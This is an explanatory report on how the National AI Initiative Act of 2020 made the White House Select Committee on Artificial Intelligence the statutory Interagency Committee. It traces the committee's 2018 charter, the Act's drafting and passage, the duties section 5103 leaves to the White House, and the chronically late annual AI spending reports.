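# How the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 gave the White House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence a basis in law

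## The Select Committee before the Act, and how the Act was passed

The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence is a group of senior US officials who coordinate federal research on artificial intelligence (AI) across departments. The White House created it in May 2018, when no law required such a body. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (the Act), in force since 1 January 2021, establishes a ten-year federal program of AI research and education, the National AI Initiative, and requires an "Interagency Committee" to coordinate it. The Act does not mention the Select Committee, but the White House gave it that role in January 2021.

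### OSTP and the NSTC

The Select Committee is connected to two White House bodies. The first is the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), whose Director advises the President on science. Congress created OSTP by statute. A subchapter of the U.S. Code, the compilation of federal laws, covers its establishment and its Director's functions.

The second is the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), a cabinet-level council through which the President coordinates science policy across agencies. Its members include the Vice President, cabinet secretaries and the heads of agencies with large research programs. President Bill Clinton established it on 23 November 1993 with *Executive Order 12881*. The President is formally the chairman, but according to an archived White House page from the first Trump administration, the OSTP Director chairs the council at the President's designation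 and OSTP oversees its day-to-day activities.

Clinton's order allows the council to "function through established or ad hoc committees, task forces, or interagency groups", but it does not require any particular committee or set a procedure for creating or closing one. The NSTC creates each committee by charter, a short document that sets its purpose, members and functions. A committee's authority therefore comes from the President through the council, and the White House can rewrite its charter, merge it into another committee or let it lapse without a vote in Congress. A president could also amend or revoke the order that established the council.

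The archived White House page puts an asterisk beside the NSTC bodies that Congress has mandated. It marks the subcommittees on quantum information science and advanced manufacturing and the committee on Arctic research, among others, but not the Select Committee.

### The 2018 charter

Michael Kratsios, then Deputy Assistant to the President for Technology Policy, announced the Select Committee on 10 May 2018 at a White House summit on AI and American industry, attended by more than 100 officials, academics and business leaders. The stated reason was that federal departments were spending billions of dollars a year on AI and related technologies and needed to coordinate more to get a better return, according to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on AI for American Industry* (2018). Federal researchers already met through an NSTC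 subcommittee on machine learning and AI, which the new committee would oversee and guide.

The charter of the National Science and Technology Council defines the Select Committee's purpose as advising and assisting the NSTC to make federal AI research and development more effective and productive. The subject matter is broad: autonomous systems, biometric identification, computer vision, human-computer interaction, machine learning, natural language processing and robotics. The charter then lists five principal functions:

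1. Facilitate planning, coordination and communication on AI research among federal departments and agencies.
2. Identify interagency priorities and plans for AI, including research critical to national security, advise the NSTC on them, and recommend options for the administration's research priorities.
3. Encourage agency programs, including partnerships with universities and industry, that strengthen competitiveness and create jobs.
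4. Find ways to improve federal datasets for use in AI, and to give researchers outside government more access to federal data and computing.
5. Coordinate with other NSTC committees and help get documents by the groups under it through NSTC clearance.

The committee's listed functions are mostly to facilitate, encourage and advise, and it has no power to direct an agency's spending. The list also doesn't require it to write a strategic plan, propose a budget or report to Congress. The closest function is the second, under which the committee could advise on "plans", but that advice goes to the NSTC.

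OSTP shared the chair with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. Under the charter, the heads of NSF and DARPA had seats, as did the director of IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, and the under secretaries responsible for standards and technology at Commerce, research and engineering at Defense, and science at Energy. The remaining seats went to parts of the President's own office: the National Security Council, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the Federal Chief Information Officer's office within OMB, and OSTP. The co-chairs could add other departments.

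The committee's members ran research organizations, and security agencies were well represented. The departments of Health, Education, Labor and Transportation had no seat of their own, although officials from Health, Labor and Transportation had attended the summit. No one from outside government had a seat either, but the charter allowed the committee to take "ad hoc advice" from private-sector groups, within the limits of the federal law on advisory committees. In a records request to NSF, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2018), a civil liberties group, objected that the government had released little about why it had formed the committee or which private groups would advise it, and that it was unclear whether the committee would consider the public's views.

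The committee soon went beyond its list of functions. It first met in June 2018 and again on 30 November, with Kratsios, NSF Director France Córdova and DARPA Director Steven Walker as co-chairs. According to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *NSTC Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence November 2018 Update* (2018), members at the second meeting discussed public comments on the government's 2016 strategic plan for AI research and how to use them in a new edition. They also instructed the groups drafting it and discussed ways to track whether agencies carried the plan out. The committee was therefore overseeing a strategic plan more than two years before any law required it to, and later co-chairs could have chosen to stop.

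It is uncertain whether the Select Committee's 2018 charter had an end date. Committees of the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) generally have one. A later, undated charter covering all NSTC committees includes a table of termination dates, nearly all of them 31 December 2021. The charter names eight committees, including the Select Committee, but the table lists only the other seven. The Select Committee may have had no fixed end date, or its date may have been in a separate charter.

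### Executive Order 13859

The charter had made the Select Committee an adviser. On 11 February 2019, President Trump gave it a program to coordinate by signing Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The order launched the American AI Initiative, a government-wide strategy and the forerunner of the similarly named program in the Act. Section 3 provides that the strategy "shall be coordinated through" the Select Committee. It also lets the committee's co-chairs determine which agencies count as "implementing agencies", which had to pursue the order's objectives. The charter had given the committee no comparable power.

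The order also set the committee some specific tasks, several with deadlines:

- By 12 May 2019 (90 days), investigate with OMB what was keeping AI researchers from using federal data and models, whether barriers to access or poor quality.
- By the same date, send recommendations on AI education and the workforce to the NSTC's committee on science education.
- By 11 June (120 days), help OMB update its guidance on how agencies catalog their data and source code.
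- By 10 August (180 days), report to the President, in coordination with the General Services Administration, on making cloud computing easier to use in federally funded AI research.

The committee was also to provide technical expertise to two other White House councils, one on government technology and one on the American worker, and be available for consultation on a federal plan for AI technical standards. Agencies that award educational grants had to tell the co-chairs each year how they were prioritizing AI in their fellowship and training programs.

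At least one product, the cloud computing recommendations, seems to have come late. The White House's *Key Strategic Documents*, a list of the administration's AI papers, dates them to November 2020, fifteen months after the deadline. The order required a report to the President but not publication, so he may have received them earlier.

Even with these additions, the order required less than Congress later would. Agencies had to send their AI spending plans and estimates to the directors of OMB and OSTP through an existing computing research program. The Select Committee had no part in proposing a budget, and its one mandatory report went to the President. The order and the charter were both executive acts, so the same president or the next could withdraw them.

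### From H.R. 6216 to the enacted text

The Act began as H.R. 6216, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020). Eddie Bernice Johnson of Texas, the Democratic chair of the House science committee, introduced it on 12 March 2020 with Frank Lucas, the committee's senior Republican, and two more members from each party. One of the bill's findings was that the federal government "lacks clear understanding" of what AI can do and how it may affect the economy and society. Another was that existing federal funding was largely insufficient for large collaborations between disciplines and between the public and private sectors.

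Section 103 gave an Interagency Committee the three duties missing from the Select Committee's charter: to write a strategic plan within two years and update it at least every three years, to propose a coordinated budget each year, and to report annually to Congress. The section did not mention the Select Committee, which had by then been at work for almost two years. It required the OSTP Director, acting through the NSTC, to "establish or designate" a committee, so the Director could either use the existing one or create a new one.

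That phrase and the three duties became law unchanged, but much of the text around them changed. The table compares section 103 of the bill with the enacted section, which is titled *Coordination by Interagency Committee* in the U.S. Code.

| | H.R. 6216, March 2020 | The Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Chairs | OSTP Director, with a yearly rotation among the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), NSF and Energy | OSTP Director, with a yearly rotation among Commerce, NSF and Energy |
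| Members | 18 named agencies, plus any the OSTP Director adds | Whichever agencies the OSTP Director and the agency's own head agree on |
| Coordination | Research, education and training, and voluntary technical standards | Research, education and workforce training |
| Annual report: spending | Broken down for every participating agency | Broken down for six named agencies, with a description of any AI research institutes |
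| Annual report: strategic plan | An assessment of how agencies are carrying it out | Nothing |
| Annual report: recipients | Two congressional committees | Fifteen congressional committees |

The switch from NIST to Commerce is minor, since NIST is part of the Commerce Department and can still supply the co-chair. Losing the list of members matters more, because the bill would have required the White House to include all eighteen agencies on it. Nine of them had no seat under the Select Committee's 2018 charter: NASA, the General Services Administration, and the departments of Health and Human Services, Education, Labor, Treasury, Transportation, State and Veterans Affairs. Under the enacted text, an agency becomes a member only if both it and OSTP agree.

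Congress probably lost the most from the change to the annual report. The bill would have required the committee to explain each year how agencies were putting the strategic plan into practice. The Act keeps the spending figures but drops this explanation, and it sends the report to many more congressional committees. The Act leaves the review of progress to the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of mainly outside experts that was also in the bill.

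The requirements for the strategic plan changed less. Congress dropped the bill's requirement that the plan cover moving AI systems out of the laboratory and measuring AI's contribution to economic growth. It added workforce training, and put "bias" on the list of societal issues for research. Under the U.S. Code, the Initiative ends ten years after 1 January 2021, whereas the bill's section on the Initiative had no expiry date.

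The Select Committee's leadership at the time did not match what either the bill or the Act required, so the White House could not give the committee the statutory role without changing who led it. DARPA had been one of the committee's three chairs since 2018, but neither text includes it in the rotation of co-chairs. Both also require the OSTP Director to be a co-chair, but the archived White House page lists Kratsios, by then the US Chief Technology Officer, as the chair from OSTP while Kelvin Droegemeier was Director.

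### The defense act and the veto

Congress passed the revised text of H.R. 6216 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021, the yearly law that sets defense policy. Lawmakers often attach unrelated measures to this act because Congress has passed one every year for decades. The AI text became Division E, separate from the act's provisions on military uses of AI. Harris (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a Congressional Research Service report, calls Division E "expansive" and counts at least three other laws from the same Congress that dealt with AI. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) still describes the National AI Initiative Act as its own work.

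On 23 December 2020, President Trump vetoed the defense bill that contained the Act, but none of his objections concerned the AI provisions. His main complaint was that the bill did not repeal Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. He also objected to renaming military bases that honored Confederate officers, to limits on withdrawing troops from Afghanistan, Germany and South Korea, and to a cap on the military construction money a president can redirect in an emergency. On 12 January 2021, his administration opened the National AI Initiative Office required by Division E, which also suggests that the AI provisions were not a reason for the veto.

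Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. The House voted 322 to 87 to override on 28 December 2020, and the Senate voted 81 to 13 on 1 January 2021. The defense act, including Division E, became law that day. Four days later the White House updated the Select Committee's charter.

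## What the law fixed and what it left to the White House

The Select Committee's basis in law is section 5103 of the Act, codified at 15 U.S.C. 9413. The section requires there to be a committee with certain chairs and duties, but it does not require the White House to keep the Select Committee.

### The text of section 5103

The first three subsections cover who creates the committee, who leads it and who sits on it:

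- **Subsection (a), creation.** The OSTP Director, "acting through" the NSTC, "shall establish or designate an Interagency Committee". Its task is to "coordinate Federal programs and activities in support of the Initiative".
- **Subsection (b), co-chairs.** The OSTP Director is one co-chair. The other is "a representative" of Commerce, NSF or Energy, whom the Director selects "on an annual rotating basis".
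- **Subsection (c), members.** The committee includes representatives of federal agencies "as considered appropriate" by the OSTP Director and the head of the agency concerned, who must agree.

The word "shall" means the Director must have some Interagency Committee, but "establish or designate" leaves open which one. Section 5102, by contrast, requires an office "to be known as" the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office, and section 5104 uses the same phrase for the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee. Section 5103 has no such phrase. Perhaps Congress wanted to let the White House use the committee it already had, but did not want to write the name of an executive body into law.

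Subsection (a) sets no deadline for the designation, but the committee's strategic plan was due by 1 January 2023, which in practice set one. The Director does not have to make the designation in any particular form, publish it or notify Congress. Subsection (b) sets no minimum rank for the "representative", whereas the 2018 charter made NSF's Director a co-chair. Subsection (b) also does not fix the order of the rotation or make clear whether each of the three agencies must get a turn.

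The Director must also act through the NSTC, which exists only by executive order. Section 5103 provides no alternative if a president dissolves the council.

### The designation in January 2021

The White House gave the Select Committee the statutory role in two steps, a week apart. Its list of AI papers dates the committee's updated charter to 5 January 2021. On 12 January, in the statement that launched the Initiative Office, the White House announced that the committee "is being expanded and made permanent" and would serve as "the senior interagency body referenced in the Act". The White House account of its AI research policy, also from the administration's last weeks, dates the change to "early January 2021", which suggests that the updated charter made it.

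The statement described the committee's new role as "overseeing" the Initiative, but the Act gives it only a coordinating role. The Act makes the President responsible for establishing and carrying out the Initiative through the Initiative Office, the Interagency Committee and agency heads.

The Trump administration left office eight days after announcing the designation. President Biden's administration could have chosen another body but kept the Select Committee. A White House page from the Biden years describes the committee as an adviser on research priorities and coordination, in terms close to the 2018 charter, and does not mention the Act. The description is only a few sentences long, so the omission is only weak evidence that the statutory role had lapsed.

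A September 2025 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, provides better evidence that the role survived. *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (GAO, 2025) describes ten bodies with a part in federal AI policy. GAO reports that the OSTP Director co-chairs the Select Committee with Commerce, NSF and Energy, which take yearly turns, as the Act requires. It also reports that the Initiative Office gives the Select Committee technical and administrative support. The Act requires the office to give that support to the Interagency Committee, so GAO evidently treats the two as the same body.

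GAO, though, credits the White House with creating the committee in May 2018, and the Act with creating the Initiative Office and the Advisory Committee. GAO worked from laws, orders, charters, agency documents and websites. OSTP officials declined to meet its auditors but sent written comments. GAO's report is therefore good evidence of the committee's formal position in 2025, but not of how often it met or what it did.

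### The 2018 charter and the statute compared

The table sets the 2018 charter beside section 5103 and shows what the White House can still decide for itself.

| | 2018 charter | Section 5103 | Left to the White House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | By the NSTC | By the OSTP Director, acting through the NSTC | Which body has the role |
| Chairs | OSTP, NSF and DARPA | The OSTP Director, with Commerce, NSF or Energy in yearly rotation | Which of the three agencies serves each year |
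| Members | Ten listed seats, plus any the co-chairs add | Agencies on which the OSTP Director and the agency's head agree | Which agencies to invite |
| Duties | Five functions, mostly advisory | Coordination, a strategic plan, a yearly budget proposal and an annual report | Any further tasks |
| Abolition | The White House could end the committee | Some Interagency Committee must exist | Whether that is the Select Committee |

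DARPA lost the most because it is no longer a co-chair, though it can still be an ordinary member if OSTP and the Pentagon agree. NSF had been a permanent co-chair but now takes turns in that role with Commerce and Energy, which had been ordinary members.

OSTP gained the most. In 2018 the National Science and Technology Council let the three co-chairs decide which other departments to add. Under the Act, the OSTP Director makes that choice, needing only the consent of the agency concerned, and also picks the other co-chair. An undated charter covering all the Council's committees also requires co-chairs to send their recommendations on major research issues to the OSTP Director for approval, so on those issues the Director both leads the Select Committee and approves its advice.

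In January 2021 the White House said it was expanding the committee, but its statement did not list the agencies joining. Many agencies already took part at a lower level, in the NSTC's subcommittee on machine learning and AI, which carries out the Select Committee's decisions. The charter lists 17 departments, agencies and White House offices as members of that subcommittee, including Education, State, NASA and others that had no seat on the Select Committee in 2018. The subcommittee's co-chairs came from OSTP, NSF, the Department of Energy and the Department of Commerce's NIST. Congress chose nearly the same agencies to lead the Interagency Committee, but because the charter is undated, it is unclear which arrangement came first.

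The committee's functions changed too. The White House account from January 2021 includes two functions from the Act that the 2018 charter lacked: overseeing the coordinated annual budget for AI and helping to coordinate the national AI research institutes. GAO lists other new functions that probably reflect the updated charter. The committee now encourages agency programs in demonstration, education and workforce training as well as research, and looks for ways to work with civil society and international allies as well as universities and industry. GAO's list omits the 2018 function of improving federal datasets and access to them, though GAO may have shortened the list.

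The Act gives the committee no new power over intelligence matters. Under its 2018 charter, the committee was to identify AI research critical to national security, and one purpose of the Initiative is to coordinate work among civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. But the section that establishes the Initiative, in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* chapter, gives no one working under it authority to direct or interfere with intelligence activities or to change how information is classified.

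### Four tests of the word "codified"

The White House said in its launch statement that the Act "codified into law and expanded" many existing AI policies, and it listed the Select Committee among them. Codifying a practice means writing it into statute, so that ending it takes another statute. The term fairly describes the updates to the strategic plan, since the Act sets a schedule for them, but it fits the committee less well, as four cases show.

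The Act does not specify the committee's name, so OSTP could rename the committee by changing its charter and keep the same chairs and duties. This is easy to imagine in 2026, since President Trump has been trying to rebrand AI as "super intelligence".

Section 5103 does not limit the OSTP Director to a single designation, so the natural reading is that the Director can later give the role to a different committee. The replacement would need the co-chairs the Act requires and would take on all the statutory duties. It would probably also have to be an NSTC body, because the Director must act through the NSTC. The subcommittee on machine learning and AI could qualify if the OSTP Director became its co-chair and the three agencies took turns in the other chair. This would satisfy the Act but move the work to less senior officials. The Select Committee would then have only its charter as a legal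 basis, as it did in 2018.

Section 5103 sets no minimum number of meetings. It requires the committee to coordinate and to produce a set of documents, which staff could prepare and members approve by email. A committee that never met could still produce the documents on time, although it would be hard to argue that it was coordinating much. If the documents stopped as well, the White House would be breaking the law, but the section provides no penalty. Congress would be the most likely to respond, since it can hold hearings, ask GAO to investigate or attach conditions to OSTP's funding.

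The Select Committee now works beside a new AI task force, which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026 and calls the "Super Intelligence Force". According to the Associated Press (2026), in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead...*, the task force is meant to coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI, and it reports to the President and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and its members include the Vice President and the secretaries of Defense and the Treasury, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

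The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. That started the 120 days, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, which would make the report due around 12 February 2027. At the meeting the members agreed to commission a study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel that includes experts from outside government. The study is to evaluate AI risks in three areas:

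- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning those with both civilian and military or harmful uses
- control of AI models and accountability for them

The task force has also told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

As press reports describe it, this body could not serve as the Interagency Committee. It reports to the President and his chief of staff instead of working through the NSTC. Its leaders come from the intelligence community and the Federal Trade Commission, but the Act requires the committee to be led by the OSTP Director and someone from Commerce, NSF or Energy. No charter can repeal the duties in section 5103, because a charter is an executive document. The Director must still maintain an Interagency Committee, and that committee must produce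 its plan, budget proposal and reports.

The two bodies also deal with different subjects. Section 5103 covers research, education and workforce training, while the task force's first study is about security risks and control of the most advanced systems. But the Act does not make the Interagency Committee the only or main place where the government coordinates AI policy. The task force includes the Vice President and cabinet secretaries, while the Select Committee is made up of research officials. If the White House settles its main AI questions in the task force, the Select Committee could lose much of its influence while keeping all its legal duties.

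### "Made permanent" and the ten-year limit

The White House's promise that the committee would be "made permanent" is hard to square with section 5101(e), under which the Initiative "shall terminate" after ten years, on 1 January 2031. GAO also records that the President's duty to carry out the Initiative's activities expires that month. The White House statement called the yearly compilation of federal AI research budgets "codified and made permanent" as well, but the Act ties that budget to the Initiative too.

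Section 5101(e) ends the Initiative, not the Interagency Committee, and section 5103 has no end date of its own. On a literal reading, the Director would still have to maintain a committee in 2031. It would have very little to do, however, because the Act defines its work by reference to the Initiative:

- It coordinates activities that agencies undertake "pursuant to the Initiative".
- Its strategic plan guides "the agencies carrying out the Initiative".
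- Its budget proposal and annual report cover spending on the Initiative.

The stronger reading seems to be that these duties end when the Initiative does, since a duty to coordinate a program means little once the program is over. A future OSTP Director could still argue that Congress would have put an end date in section 5103 if it had wanted the committee to stop.

The Select Committee could continue under either reading. It worked under its charter alone for more than two years before the Act, and a president could keep it going that way after 2030. It would then have no statutory duties, and the White House could close it without finding a replacement.

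"Permanent" may have meant only that the Select Committee's charter would no longer have an expiry date. That would explain why the committee is missing from the table of end dates in the undated charter of the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC). An NSTC body with a basis in law could still need renewal. The same NSTC charter marks two subcommittees, on computing research and on international science coordination, as mandated by Congress, yet gives both an end date of 31 December 2021. If the White House did remove the Select Committee's end date in January 2021, the Act did not require it to do so, and a later administration could put a date back.

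### Reauthorization

Congress can extend the Initiative by reauthorizing the Act, and the House Science Committee has begun work on this. On 14 January 2026, its research and technology subcommittee held a hearing on the administration's AI Action Plan, a set of policy recommendations from July 2025. The hearing was meant partly to inform reauthorization legislation that the committee would consider, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). The only witness was Michael Kratsios, who had announced the Select Committee in 2018 and was now OSTP Director. Section 5103 has the OSTP Director choose the Interagency Committee and co-chair it.

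A bill that only moved the end date in section 5101(e) would extend the Interagency Committee's duties and leave the White House's discretion unchanged. To protect the Select Committee itself, Congress would have to name it in section 5103 in place of the words "establish or designate". Congress could also restore the list of member agencies from the original House bill or set a minimum rank for members, which would make it harder to meet the law with a committee of junior officials. If the law named the Select Committee, the White House would need an act of Congress to replace it or merge it with another body.

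## The committee's duties and its ties to the Initiative Office and the Advisory Committee

Apart from writing the strategic plan, the Interagency Committee has four duties under section 5103. It must coordinate federal AI research, education and training; propose a joint budget each year; consider outside advice; and report spending to Congress. Only the spending report has a deadline and leaves a public record, and every report so far has come out late.

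### Coordination and the joint budget

The duty to coordinate covers research, development, demonstration, education and workforce training that agencies undertake "pursuant to the Initiative". Groups below the Select Committee do much of the daily work. GAO's September 2025 review lists two of them, the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) subcommittee on machine learning and AI and a working group on AI research in the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) program. The NITRD program has coordinated federal computing research since 1991, and its AI working group covers 32 agencies. Four of the subcommittee's seats, including those of the FBI and the National Security Agency, were vacant in November 2024, according to the roster in the NSTC's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024).

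The White House can also coordinate AI research in other ways. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, under which the Energy Department is linking federal supercomputers, laboratories and datasets into a single AI platform for science. OSTP coordinates the participating agencies through the NSTC, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). An executive order created the mission, so the President could choose its leaders without following the Act's rules on co-chairs.

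Congress also gave the committee a temporary role in planning a national AI research resource, which would provide shared computing and data for researchers. Under the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* and the section after it, four of the twelve members of the planning task force had to come from the Interagency Committee.

The budget duty is more demanding than coordination, at least as written. Each year the committee must propose to OMB a "coordinated interagency budget for the Initiative", designed so that "the balance of funding" is sufficient to meet the Initiative's goals. OMB does not have to accept the proposal. Agencies' proposals to OMB are normally confidential, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the committee submits one.

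In January 2021 the White House described this duty as an "annual AI budget rollup". A rollup adds up what agencies are already requesting, but the proposal the Act describes would have to reach OMB before the President's budget was final, while it could still shift money between agencies.

### The annual spending report

The committee must report to Congress within 90 days after each presidential budget request, starting with the request for fiscal year 2022. The report must summarize the Initiative's budget for that year and the year before. It must also break down spending for six agencies and describe any National AI Research Institutes, which are university-based centers funded mainly through NSF.

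The government publishes this information in the annual supplement that the NITRD program already had to send Congress under a 1991 law on high-performance computing, rather than in a separate document. The latest is the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement*, published in May 2026 for the fiscal 2026 budget. Its opening page identifies it as the annual report required by the Act.

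The supplement puts the President's request for AI research at just over $2.8 billion. Of this, $1,834 million is for programs mainly about AI, and $989 million is for AI work within other computing programs, such as robotics or data analysis. The supplement lists the two kinds of spending in separate tables. Adding them together for the six agencies named in the Act gives these totals:

| Agency | 2025 estimate ($ million) | 2026 request ($ million) | Change |
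|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 1,473 | 835 | −43% |
| NSF | 890 | 517 | −42% |
| Defense, including DARPA | 855 | 636 | −26% |
| Energy | 646 | 531 | −18% |
| Agriculture | 111 | 99 | −11% |
| Commerce | 69 | 64 | −7% |
| All other agencies | 148 | 141 | −5% |
| Total | 4,191 | 2,823 | −33% |

The request was therefore about a third below the previous year's estimate. The supplement attributes the drop in computing research as a whole to agencies' search for savings and their tendency to spend more in high-priority areas than the President requests.

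The figures also don't clearly show that the committee influenced the joint budget. At the National Institutes of Health, which accounts for most of the health department's AI research, the request cut AI by 41%, the same percentage as the institutes' computing research as a whole. That looks more like a general cut applied to AI than a decision about how much AI research the institutes should do. NSF's request did favor AI, cutting it by 42% and computing research as a whole by 57%, but NSF could have made that choice without the committee.

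The supplement presents the request as supporting the priorities of the AI Action Plan. The President sent the budget to Congress on 2 May 2025, and the White House published the Action Plan on 23 July, so budget officials could have used the plan to shape the request only if they had worked from a draft.

Measured against section 5103(e), the supplement does well on money and badly on most other points:

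- **Years covered.** It covers three fiscal years, one more than the Act requires.
- **Agencies.** It breaks down spending for all six named agencies and more than a dozen other agencies and offices.
- **Institutes.** It does not describe the AI Research Institutes and only links to an NSF web page about them. The fiscal 2025 edition had a separate appendix, NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes*.
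- **Preparation.** The Act requires the Interagency Committee to prepare the report, but the supplement is credited to the NITRD subcommittee alone. The fiscal 2025 edition also credited the subcommittee on machine learning and AI, which reports to the Select Committee.
- **Deadline.** The report was due on 31 July 2025 and came out at least nine months late.

Congress may have received the report before the public did, but not by the deadline, because the report cites a presidential memorandum issued after that date, on 19 December 2025.

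Earlier reports were late too. The table compares their release dates, taken from NITRD's list of past editions (*Supplement to the President's Budget*), with the dates presidents sent their budgets to Congress.

| Fiscal year | Budget sent | Report due | Report published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 28 May 2021 | 26 August 2021 | 3 December 2021 | 3 months |
| 2023 | 28 March 2022 | 26 June 2022 | 29 November 2022 | 5 months |
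| 2024 | 9 March 2023 | 7 June 2023 | 16 November 2023 | 5 months |
| 2025 | 11 March 2024 | 9 June 2024 | 27 November 2024 | Over 5 months |
| 2026 | 2 May 2025 | 31 July 2025 | May 2026 | At least 9 months |

A report was published for every fiscal year from 2022 to 2026, but each came out after the fiscal year it covered had begun on 1 October, and the 2026 report came out more than halfway through that year. Congress is supposed to settle spending before October, so the reports were of little use in those decisions. The administration released its fiscal 2027 budget in April 2026, which made the next report due in July. NITRD had not listed that report by the due date, and it is unclear whether it has appeared since.

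### Duties under the order and duties under the Act

The Select Committee also has duties under Executive Order 13859, the 2019 order that made it the coordinator of the American AI Initiative. A dispute between GAO and OSTP over one of these duties shows how hard they can be to enforce.

The order lets the committee's co-chairs determine which agencies are "implementing agencies". In November 2020, OMB issued a memorandum, M-21-06, on how agencies should regulate private uses of AI. It required implementing agencies with regulatory powers to send OMB their plans for complying. GAO (2023), in *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements*, found that OSTP had not told agencies which of them were implementing agencies, and recommended that OSTP send them a list.

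OSTP refused, arguing that the order required it and the Select Committee to determine which agencies were implementing agencies but did not require anyone to tell the agencies, according to FedScoop's *OSTP, GAO still differ on informing agencies of implementing status on AI*. GAO replied that some agencies had not known their status and so were unsure what the memorandum required of them. OSTP's reading fits the order's wording, but an agency can hardly carry out a duty it doesn't know it has. The recommendation was still open in July 2025. By GAO's count, only three agencies had carried out any of its 2023 recommendations by then, and OSTP was not one of them.

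The same problem is less likely under the Act. An agency joins the Interagency Committee only if its head agrees, so it must know that it is a member. The Act also specifies who receives the spending report, what it must contain and when it is due, so a late report is easy to identify. Even so, the committee has missed the due date five times.

Duties under an order can also outlast their purpose. GAO's 2025 list of current requirements still includes the Select Committee's duty to advise the National Council for the American Worker. OSTP told GAO that the council no longer exists, but GAO kept the duty on the list because the order remains in effect.

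GAO's 2025 review lists nine current government-wide AI requirements for OSTP and the bodies under it. Eight come from the Act, and the ninth, which applies to the defunct council, comes from the order. The review does not test whether OSTP and the committee met these requirements, so it does not record the late spending reports as failures.

### The Initiative Office

The Act gives the Interagency Committee a staff. Section 5102 requires the OSTP Director to "establish or designate" the National AI Initiative Office and to appoint its director. The appointment does not need Senate approval. The U.S. Code gives the office's director four tasks:

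1. Give the Interagency Committee and the Advisory Committee technical and administrative help.
2. Act as the government's contact for agencies, companies, universities, nonprofits, states and others who want to exchange information about federal AI work.
3. Conduct regular public outreach, including to civil rights and disability rights organizations.
4. Promote access across the government to the technologies, best practices and expertise that the Initiative produces.

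The office must have "sufficient staff", including some on loan from the agencies on the Interagency Committee. The OSTP Director must send Congress a yearly estimate of the office's costs, with a summary of what each agency will contribute. The provision on costs calls the office the "Initiative Coordination Office", a name probably left over from an earlier draft.

The White House described a more powerful body when it opened the office on 12 January 2021. It announced that the office was "charged with overseeing and implementing" the national AI strategy and would be the "central hub" for federal coordination in AI research and policymaking.

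The Act supports only part of this description. The office does help implement the Initiative, since it is one of the bodies through which the President must carry it out. But the Act makes the Interagency Committee responsible for coordinating agencies and writing the strategic plan, and none of the office's four tasks includes supervising the committee or setting policy. Because the office is part of OSTP, the OSTP Director could give it a larger role, but a later Director could legally take that role away.

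OSTP itself now seems to have the larger role. The House Science Committee credits OSTP with leading development of the 2025 AI Action Plan and overseeing its implementation.

The office's first director was Lynne Parker, a computer scientist who was also deputy chief technology officer and worked at OSTP under both Trump and Biden, according to Physics World's *Trump nominates AI experts for key science positions*. Parker left in 2022. Karen Kornbluh was director by November 2024, according to the fiscal 2025 budget supplement, but it is unclear who, if anyone, held the post for much of the time between them. *OSTP Names Mark Latonero National AI Initiative Office Deputy Director* (Cooper, 2024) reports that Latonero, a former Commerce Department official, was appointed deputy.

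It is also unclear whether the office now has a director. GAO, working largely from documents, listed the office as an existing body in September 2025 but did not name a director. The 2026 budget supplement omits the office from its title, where it had appeared since the fiscal 2022 edition, and from its list of participants. This is only weak evidence that the office has closed, because the new list is much shorter and, apart from naming the NSTC's chair and executive director, includes only agencies.

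OSTP's budget does not settle the question either, because Congress usually funds OSTP through one account without dividing the money among its activities. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested about $8 million for all of OSTP and 33 full-time positions, up from 24 in fiscal 2025. With so few positions of its own, OSTP would probably need to borrow staff from other agencies to run the Initiative Office as Congress intended.

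### The Advisory Committee

The third body, the National AI Advisory Committee, brings in people from outside government. Section 5104 requires the Secretary of Commerce to establish it and appoint its members, after consulting the OSTP Director and five other senior officials. The members must represent a broad range of expertise, including expertise from universities, companies, civil rights organizations and federal laboratories.

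The Advisory Committee advises the President and the Initiative Office on thirteen subjects, including American competitiveness, the workforce and "progress toward artificial general intelligence". A subcommittee advises on AI in law enforcement, including facial recognition. The Act required the Advisory Committee to submit its first report to the President and ten congressional committees by 1 January 2022, and requires another at least every three years.

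Congress connected this body to the Interagency Committee in a loop:

1. The Interagency Committee sets goals and metrics for the Initiative in its strategic plan.
2. The Advisory Committee reviews how far the Initiative has met the goals, using those metrics, and whether the plan is helping to keep the United States ahead in AI.
3. It sends its findings to the President, Congress and the Initiative Office.
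4. The Interagency Committee must "take into consideration" its recommendations, along with existing reports and the views of universities, states, industry and others.

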